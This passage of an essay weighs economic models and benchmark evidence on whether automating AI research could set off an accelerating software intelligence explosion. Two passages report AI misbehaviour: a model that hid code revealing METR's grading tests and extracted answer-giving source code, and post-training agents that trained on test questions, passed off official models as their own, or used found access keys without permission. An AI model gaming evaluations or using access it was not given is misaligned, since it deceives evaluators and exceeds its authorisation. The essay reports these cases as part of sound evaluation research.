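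Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress on their own can do so together. Nine economists, including Trammell and Cunningham, work out a similar condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and find that the strengths of the loops add up. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.8, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration, would gradually die out on its own. If AI profits also paid for more training chips and data, adding 0.15, and for more chips to run experiments and automated researchers, adding 0.1, the total would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate.

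In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research leads to a singularity within six years, with only 5% of research automated in other sectors. They also find that tasks that resist automation do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. This is a mathematical singularity, so Ord's doubts about infinitely short steps apply. Most of the growth would come at the very end of the six years, as is usual in models of this type.

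The wider loops are stronger but slower, since new chips take years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. If the software loop is slightly too weak, automating AI research could still lead to accelerating progress, but over years rather than months, and only if AI also does some of the work in other industries.

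### How an acceleration could fizzle

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates how close the software loop is to the threshold now. Its authors multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result exceeds 1:

1. how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, which is r again
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
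3. how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves

They set the first number at 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs had roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. The second number then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two versions of Anthropic's model.

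To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. AI had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when its effect on productivity was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They consider the staff's estimate very likely too high, so the real figure is probably lower.

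Chan and colleagues base their judgement that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion on this calculation, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The threshold also depends on r, and would fall from 15% to 11% if r were 1.39 instead of 1. Averaging since early 2025 can hide a recent increase. AI's contribution per point seems to be growing, and the calculation does not include the newest models.

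Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that AI stayed above it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use 50 units of computation each, and AI is good at improving only the second. Once AI has made the second process ten times more efficient, training takes 55 units instead of 100. Even if the second process needed no computation, training would still take 50. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stop at a twofold gain in efficiency, unless AI learned to improve the first process too.

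The authors call this a growth spurt, and think AI is very likely to help more with some parts of training than with others. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

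Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote a short commentary for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They listed the ways an acceleration could fizzle out but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Research skill and general ability

The simplest models start from the point where AI can do all of AI research, while Tadepalli's model tracks the share it can do. The mathematics in both cases is the same whether the AI is general or narrow, so we can't use these models to decide whether AI research requires general intelligence.

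The models are not much better at predicting what the loop would produce. Ord points out that *A* in these models usually measures efficiency, so they describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats this as a rough lower bound, because automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that current training methods would produce a system that was good at everything, even with unlimited computation, because there is no clear way to score the results of some kinds of work.

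A measure can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some task, this time becomes infinite, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100% and it may still be unable to do anything else.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is the only one of these models to separate "narrow" capability, which improves algorithms, from "broad" capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for the loop to accelerate includes only narrow capability, so AI could rapidly get better at AI research while hardly improving at anything else.

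Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency makes an AI system 10% better at running a hospital ward, the second 5% better, the third 2.5% better, and so on. However many doublings follow, the system will never be more than about 21% better than when it started. A faster loop would only bring it to that limit sooner. If Reed is right about missing experience, much of the economy will follow this pattern.

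For AI capability as a whole, however, the authors' best guess is that the effect of better software will hardly change, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily as companies used more computation for training. They still think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near future than broad ones. But a narrow acceleration could spread, they say, if a system that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far less data, since that method could be useful for almost any job.

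The index's steady rise only weakly supports their best guess, because the index combines benchmarks, which mostly cover tasks that someone has found a way to score. It could keep rising at the same rate even if AI had stopped getting better at tasks that are hard to score, such as running a hospital ward.

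## What past algorithmic progress shows about returns and compute

No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can measure r directly. Economists estimate it by comparing how many times software efficiency and research effort doubled over the same past period. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes a rough estimate this way. He assumes algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years (6.6 doublings), while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold (3.3 doublings). That makes r about 2, well above the threshold of 1.

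But AI companies also used far more computation each year, so if we count only researchers, we credit them with all the progress that the extra chips made possible. An automated company would have vastly more researchers but roughly the same chips. To judge whether better algorithms alone could sustain the feedback loop, we need to know how much past progress depended on more chips.

### Estimates from papers and company accounts

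Ho and Whitfill (2025) made the estimates behind the 17-month example in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured progress using earlier estimates of how quickly each field's algorithms had become more efficient. They measured effort by counting the papers published in the field each year, as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as a count of the papers' authors.

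The earlier estimates give one average rate of progress per field instead of yearly figures, so they are consistent with many values of r. Ho and Whitfill therefore started from a broad range of possible values and calculated how well each fitted the data. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

| Field | 90% interval for r | Doublings of research effort needed per software doubling |
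|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.4 to 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 | 2.6 to 0.4 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.9 to 0.3 |

A fully automated loop supplies one doubling of research effort per software doubling. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, keeping up the pace could take more or less than that, so the data are consistent with either a loop that dies out or one that speeds up. The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but its lower end is close to 1. These intervals also depend on the questionable assumptions that the growth equation is right and that papers are a fair measure of research.

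Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort partly because ideas cross between fields. Residual connections came to language models from computer vision, for example, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. This could bias the estimate of r in either direction. If the missing work grew more slowly than the work Ho and Whitfill counted, total effort grew more slowly than they assumed, and the true r is higher than their estimate.

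Ho and Whitfill also estimated r by counting compute as well as staff. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimated that compute takes about two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight in measuring research effort, which then grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, r is about 0.96. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill co-wrote, later set r at 1 on similar grounds.

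The tripling is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews published estimates with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is now about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold, the estimate of r based on OpenAI would rise from 0.96 to about 2. But Whitfill points out that the 2024 paper behind the threefold figure, which Ho co-wrote, assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. So r could be well above or well below 1, even before we consider what produced the gains.

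### How much came from larger training runs

The same 2024 paper estimated that training algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same quality. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold.

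The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017. At small scale, all the changes they tested together made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76 times. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger than what they could explain.

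Larger training runs explained most of the gap. As Gundlach and colleagues scaled up their runs, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated this trend to about 77-fold for typical 2017 training budgets. For 2023 budgets, they estimated that switching to an early transformer was worth 352-fold. They estimated that the Chinchilla correction to the scaling laws, which also matters more in large runs, contributed another factor of 3.7, and that all the other improvements they included contributed a factor of 2.6. These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, more than ten of which come from the two improvements that depend on scale.

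Training on more compute can look like algorithmic progress, depending on which algorithm is used as the baseline. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. If nobody had come up with a new idea after 2017 and a company had simply trained transformers on more and more chips, its algorithms would seem to improve every year compared with an LSTM, but not compared with the previous year's transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example from "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

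This would make historical estimates of r too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because they count gains from larger training runs as the result of research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach's figures to estimate the size of the effect. With training budgets rising as they actually did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With training fixed at a small budget of 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that slower progress would have come from the switch to the transformer. If we cut Ho and Whitfill's central estimates in the same proportion, they fall from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.65–1.0.

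Davidson made a similar correction using computer vision. Epoch AI had found that efficiency in that field doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI had found a doubling time of 16 months when it tracked the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Davidson therefore cut his estimate of r from about 3 to about 1.7, which is still above 1. He reasoned that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and that they would have no new scale to move to if the chips stayed the same.

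The main weakness of Gundlach's result is that it extrapolates from LSTM runs of fewer than 10^17 operations to runs of about 10^22, so a small error in the trend would change the result a lot. Ho also points out that AI improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on larger runs. Gundlach's study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the reinforcement learning that produces those models, though Forethought suspects that this training works poorly below a certain size.

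Scale-dependent algorithms could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each large increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms available, including some that would have looked useless before. If automated researchers arrived just after such an increase, many of these algorithms might still be unexplored. Past progress would then be a poor guide to r, and estimates based on it could be too high or too low.

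### How much came from better data

Software progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data had a much larger effect. He says a GPT-4-sized model trained on GPT-3's data would be substantially worse on every benchmark, even if that dataset were large enough. Probably nobody has trained such a model, so it is easy to credit the improvement to scale or algorithms instead.

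Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much newer data and newer methods improved the training of small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published method for building and training a model. They trained models on combinations of these, such as a 2019 method with 2025 data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In their largest runs, the newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient.

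Gundlach and colleagues estimate that data contributed at most a threefold gain, so the two studies seem to disagree, but they cover different periods and measure different things. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also found a modest 3.7-fold gain from newer methods, which fits the Gundlach study's finding that later changes to the transformer added little at small scale.

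Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models. Bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can learn from almost anything. They also think much research on model design shouldn't be judged by efficiency, because its main benefit was to make very large training runs possible. Without it, such runs tended to become unstable or run out of memory. This makes past progress look even more dependent on chips, because many improvements were useful only to people with a great many chips.

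If most progress came from data, r could again be lower than it seems. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, also inflates estimates of progress. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore reduce the compute needed to run automated researchers without making the best model any better.

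However, automated researchers could do much of this work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that they could find many such improvements by training small models on different selections of data and keeping whatever worked. So even if much of the past progress came from better data rather than clever algorithms, that doesn't necessarily weaken the case for a software explosion.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

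Economists call two inputs substitutes if a business can easily use more of one in place of the other, and complements if it needs both together. Buses and taxis are substitutes for many journeys, while taxis and taxi drivers are complements. In AI research, labour and compute would be substitutes if careful thought could replace most experiments, and complements if every good idea still needed a test that used a lot of compute.

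The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important to research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and a company gets an unlimited supply of researchers. The standard formula then gives these limits:

| σ | How much research effort could rise |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | No limit |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
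| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | Not at all |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30-fold on the speed-up if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.83. A burst of very rapid progress is therefore possible even if the two are complements. The burst could be large or trivial, depending on how far below 1 the elasticity is, which is unknown.

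Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, the loop accelerates progress whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort counts towards the loop. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, so they divide r by three. Their central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07. The assumption about chips therefore matters more than whether r is 1.2 or 1.9.

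Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's use of compute per employee changed as wages rose and compute became cheaper. It increased greatly, as one would expect if compute could replace staff. This version of the estimate gives σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

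Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments large enough to show what works in the biggest models. If the price of computation halves while the largest training runs grow eightfold, a full-sized experiment costs four times as much. If wages only double, experiments become twice as expensive relative to researchers. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

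So the same companies' records support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. The records are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is somewhat uncertain too, since it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently.

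Using small experiments in place of large ones gives researchers a one-time gain. If they can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this doesn't change the condition for an explosion unless researchers keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

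### The objection that chips set the pace

A reader who replied to Cotra's 2022 update doubted that labour was the main limit on AI progress. Minerva and Chinchilla then held the records on prominent benchmarks for mathematics and academic knowledge, respectively. The reader thought both systems combined fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques with an enormous amount of compute, and argued that removing the human researchers would not make the computers run any faster.

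Chinchilla only partly supports the objection. It outperformed Gopher because of a better rule for allocating compute, but finding that rule took hundreds of training runs.

People inside AI companies also tend to see compute as the limit. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. The report concludes that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with this 900-fold increase in labour. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme about five times faster.

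That guess fits Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight for compute surprisingly well, since 10^(2/3) is about 4.6. By the same formula, ten times as many researchers would make progress only about 2.2 times faster. A million times as many would make progress 100 times faster, if they did not get in each other's way. The formula allows the large initial burst that Aschenbrenner expects, even though the loop would be too weak to sustain it.

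The strong link between training compute and performance also fits the objection. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance among the best ones. However, this shows how much compute matters in the final training run. A company with plenty of chips for training could still learn most of what it needs from small experiments.

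Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling version he has heard of the objection that compute limits algorithmic progress. Bradbury asks why academic machine learning researchers have contributed so little if research labour is the main constraint. There are at least tens of thousands of them, while the teams behind most progress at the leading companies numbered perhaps a thousand in total. His answer is that academics lack the compute.

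Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are of comparable quality, and that until recently most academics did not work on large language models. He says those who did lacked access to what the companies had learned, and often compared a new method with a badly tuned old one, so nobody could tell whether the new one was better. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI, yet did not seem to be far ahead in algorithms.

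The comparison is inconclusive because academics lack both compute and inside knowledge, and either could explain the result. But Bradbury's question still weakens any argument that rests on the number of researchers alone. Besides showing that a company could run 100 million copies, proponents of an explosion have to explain how the copies would avoid whatever held the academics back.

Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would waste far less compute. He asked colleagues at AI companies how much they could save if they made no careless mistakes and ran only the most informative experiments, and they agreed that most projects could manage with a third to a tenth of the compute. He also describes a senior researcher who repeatedly predicted the results of an intern's proposed experiments without running them. An AI trained to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments might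 do this far better than any person.

He also expects automated researchers to rely on small experiments, and notes that the original transformer needed only eight chips for a few days. Small experiments could have found one of the two most important improvements in Gundlach's list but would probably have missed the other. In Gundlach's small runs, the transformer was already clearly better than the LSTM, so a company would not have needed a huge cluster to notice the improvement. But the mistake in Kaplan's scaling laws hardly mattered at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and became serious only in larger models.

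Aschenbrenner also answers that every improvement in efficiency reduces the compute an experiment needs. This is true if the experiments stay the same size. If a company uses the improvement to build a more capable model and then needs experiments that match it, the number it can run stays the same. A company could avoid this by developing smaller models with similar abilities and experimenting on those, at least until it needed to know whether the results applied to its best model.

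Fewer bugs and better choices can save only a limited amount of compute. They could make progress ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner argues, without making the feedback loop strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. His case for a burst of progress is therefore stronger than his case that a limited supply of chips would not eventually stop it.

### The experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and old data, and would now learn more from experiments. They propose, among other things, varying data and algorithms separately, which is essentially what Patel and Han did. But Patel and Han's largest runs used about one sixty-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022, so their result may not hold for the models that matter most.

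Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well algorithms discovered in small runs work in large ones. Gundlach's scaling experiments are a start. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses evidence from public "speedruns", in which people compete to train a language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Most of the progress on the medium-sized benchmark came from scaling up innovations from the small one. This is encouraging for saving compute, but both models are tiny by the standards of AI companies. Only a company with enough chips to train a leading model could run a decisive test.

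The most direct proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, compute would be a weak constraint. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ, but no such trial with human researchers seems to have appeared by December 2026.

AI agents make the experiment much cheaper, because researchers can start identical copies with different budgets. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment for this, in which an agent spends a fixed budget generating data, training models and evaluating them. The experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same.

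Two other studies recorded how much compute agents chose to use, with different results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 when the agent and model stayed the same. In *Scientist World* (2026), the hours of compute an agent used explained almost none of the variation in its score, while separate ratings of the quality of its research tracked the scores closely. Neither study assigned compute at random. An agent whose work is going well may carry on for longer, and one that is stuck may use a lot of compute without making progress.

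*MLS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing Aschenbrenner's claim that automated researchers would use compute more wisely. Its standard test lets agents do three full-sized training runs of a small language model. In a variation, five agents could instead divide the compute for two of those runs among experiments of any size. This gave them more options for the same compute, but their results generally got worse. The agents were poor at choosing informative experiments and at judging which results from small experiments would carry over to larger models, the two skills Aschenbrenner expects to make up for a shortage of chips. The result is weak evidence about agents released after the first half of 2026, but anyone can repeat the test with each new generation.

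## How AI systems perform when tested on AI research

No AI system can do all of an AI researcher's job, so no experiment can show directly whether a narrow system could. But researchers have tested AI on many parts of the job. These tests show which parts AI does well, and give some idea of whether it becomes good at them before other kinds of work.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was the first careful comparison of AI agents with people. Wijk and colleagues had 61 experts spend eight hours at a time on seven machine learning problems, and gave AI agents the same problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents improved quickly at first and then got stuck.

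Those agents are long out of date. In newer tests, agents do very well when the experimenters set the goal and the scoring in advance, but much less well when the agents have to decide these themselves.

### Time horizons

METR uses a *time horizon* to measure how demanding a task an AI system can do. A 50% time horizon of two hours means METR expects the system to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The system usually works several times faster than the expert.

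According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come from skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, who do the tasks as quickly as they can. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *k* is 1. The agent would then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. Someone who wanted to hand over work without checking it would care most about that last figure, which METR does not publish because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

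Clark reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

METR's time-horizon measurements became less reliable as models improved, because few of its tasks were long enough to challenge them. METR now considers measurements above 16 hours from that task set unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

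GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. METR (2026) reports that the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. On another task, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. R&D World reports that counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

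METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

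The tasks are mostly well-defined problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. Real work is also messier. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's.

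### Tasks with a score to improve

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a program can score each attempt. Clark collects several examples of such tasks that resemble parts of a research engineer's job.

| Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix reported problems in real software (SWE-bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Reproduce a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
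| Compete in 75 machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speed up the training of a small language model (Anthropic) | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the training program in the last row four times faster. AI has achieved a much larger speedup, but we can't tell from this comparison what the same researcher could achieve in a month.

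A high score also doesn't guarantee usable work. METR asked some human maintainers to review AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, and found that they would reject almost half. Code can pass every test and still be badly organised or break something the tests don't cover. The solutions came from older models than the one that scored 93.9%, but a better score on the same tests can't show whether newer models still have these problems.

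Some companies have used AI in this way to improve their own AI systems. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AI was thus already speeding up AI training in 2025, but this feedback was tiny.

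Weco AI, a start-up, used a similar search to improve an AI research agent. Its agent AIDE treats machine learning engineering as a search through a branching tree of programs. It switches between improving its best working program and repairing broken ones, according to *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of such agents. AI Engineer explains that in Weco's newer system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the inner research agent and keeps the changes that score better within a fixed testing budget. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days without human help, the rewritten agent beat a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

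Weco calls this the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. The self-improvement was limited, since AIDE² rewrote the *harness*, the program that gives a language model instructions and lets it use tools, but did not change the model itself. Still, the harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In one test of AI research, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in the company's own harness and 7.7% in a general-purpose one. But if the gains come from helping a model make full use of abilities it already has, they should run out once it does, unless the better agent also helps build a better model.

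### Post-training a model

That score comes from a test in which agents do have to improve a model. After pre-training a language model, AI companies *post-train* it to be a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the post-training on their own. Each agent got a small model that had only been pre-trained, a benchmark on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one powerful chip. The agent had to find data, choose a method and write all the code. Rank and colleagues compared the resulting models with the official versions, which the developers' own staff had post-trained.

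In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make one of Google's small Gemma models better at writing short programs. The agent checked that the model solved none of the test problems at the start, found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove any test problems from it. It then started training on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. When that training run timed out, the agent had less than four hours left, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent did competent engineering and recovered well from its mistake, but a person with some experience would probably have worked out the training time first.

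The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official versions averaged 51.1%. It closed 36% of the gap (15.7 of 43.6 percentage points). The average is weighted so that each benchmark counts equally towards this share, which hides very large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version | Share of gap closed |
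|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Writing short programs | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The original models scored below 25% on the science questions, which is what random guessing would score, at least partly because they often failed to answer in the right format. The agent only brought them up to the level of guessing. Rank and colleagues also found that showing the original models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average score to 18.1%, an increase about two-thirds as large as the best agent's.

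On the other hand, the agents had far fewer resources than official post-training, which can take thousands of hours of chip time. They still sometimes beat the official models. One agent trained a Gemma model to score 89% on a benchmark for using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's official version. However, Google was training a model for general use, while the agent only had to improve performance on that benchmark.

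Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Clark reports that the best systems scored between 25% and 28% by April 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that improved results by giving agents more structure, such as a shared memory of which datasets had helped. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting the official model as their own work, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect cheating, and gave any agent caught cheating the original model's score.

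### Changing how a model learns

On PostTrainBench, the agents mostly found data and applied known methods. Inventing a better method is harder and potentially more valuable, because every later training run can benefit. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using ten pieces of research software that each train or modify a model in a different way. An agent had four hours on one chip to improve the method, with a quick approximate test to guide it. Chi and colleagues then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model on a measure the agent could not check.

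The scoring scale runs from 0, for a model that has learned nothing, to 1, for a perfect result, and the original method scores 0.1. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below the original method.

The scale understates how well the agents did. No human researcher could get a perfect score on one of the tasks in four hours either, because that would require a very small model to solve every problem in a difficult mathematics competition. No people attempted the tasks, so we don't know whether the agents did better or worse than an expert would have.

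Of the 263 agent submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 left the learning method alone and adjusted things like the length of training or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by giving it a different goal. They averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so this comparison exaggerates how much the changes themselves helped.

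Agents also changed how the model learned more often when Chi and colleagues allowed them more reasoning, doing so in 64% of submissions at the highest setting, compared with 8% at the lowest. An increase this large suggests that the agents were capable of thinking about learning methods. Scores rose too, but only from 0.094 to 0.196.

A few submissions were impressive. In one task, the original software combined 72 versions of a model by taking a plain average. An agent built a faster way to test combinations, cutting each test from about 190 seconds to 0.38, and used it to compare five methods. In another task, a model was supposed to learn a puzzle by trial and error. Several agents instead computed the best move at every step and trained the model to copy it, which gave a perfect score. Good researchers look for shortcuts like this, but this one works only for problems that a program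 can already solve.

Chi and colleagues also mention an earlier setup called autoresearch, in which an agent can edit anything in a single training program. The agent's edits were much like a search for better settings, and conventional optimisation methods did that search better. Evidently, the freedom to rewrite a program is not enough to make an agent invent something.

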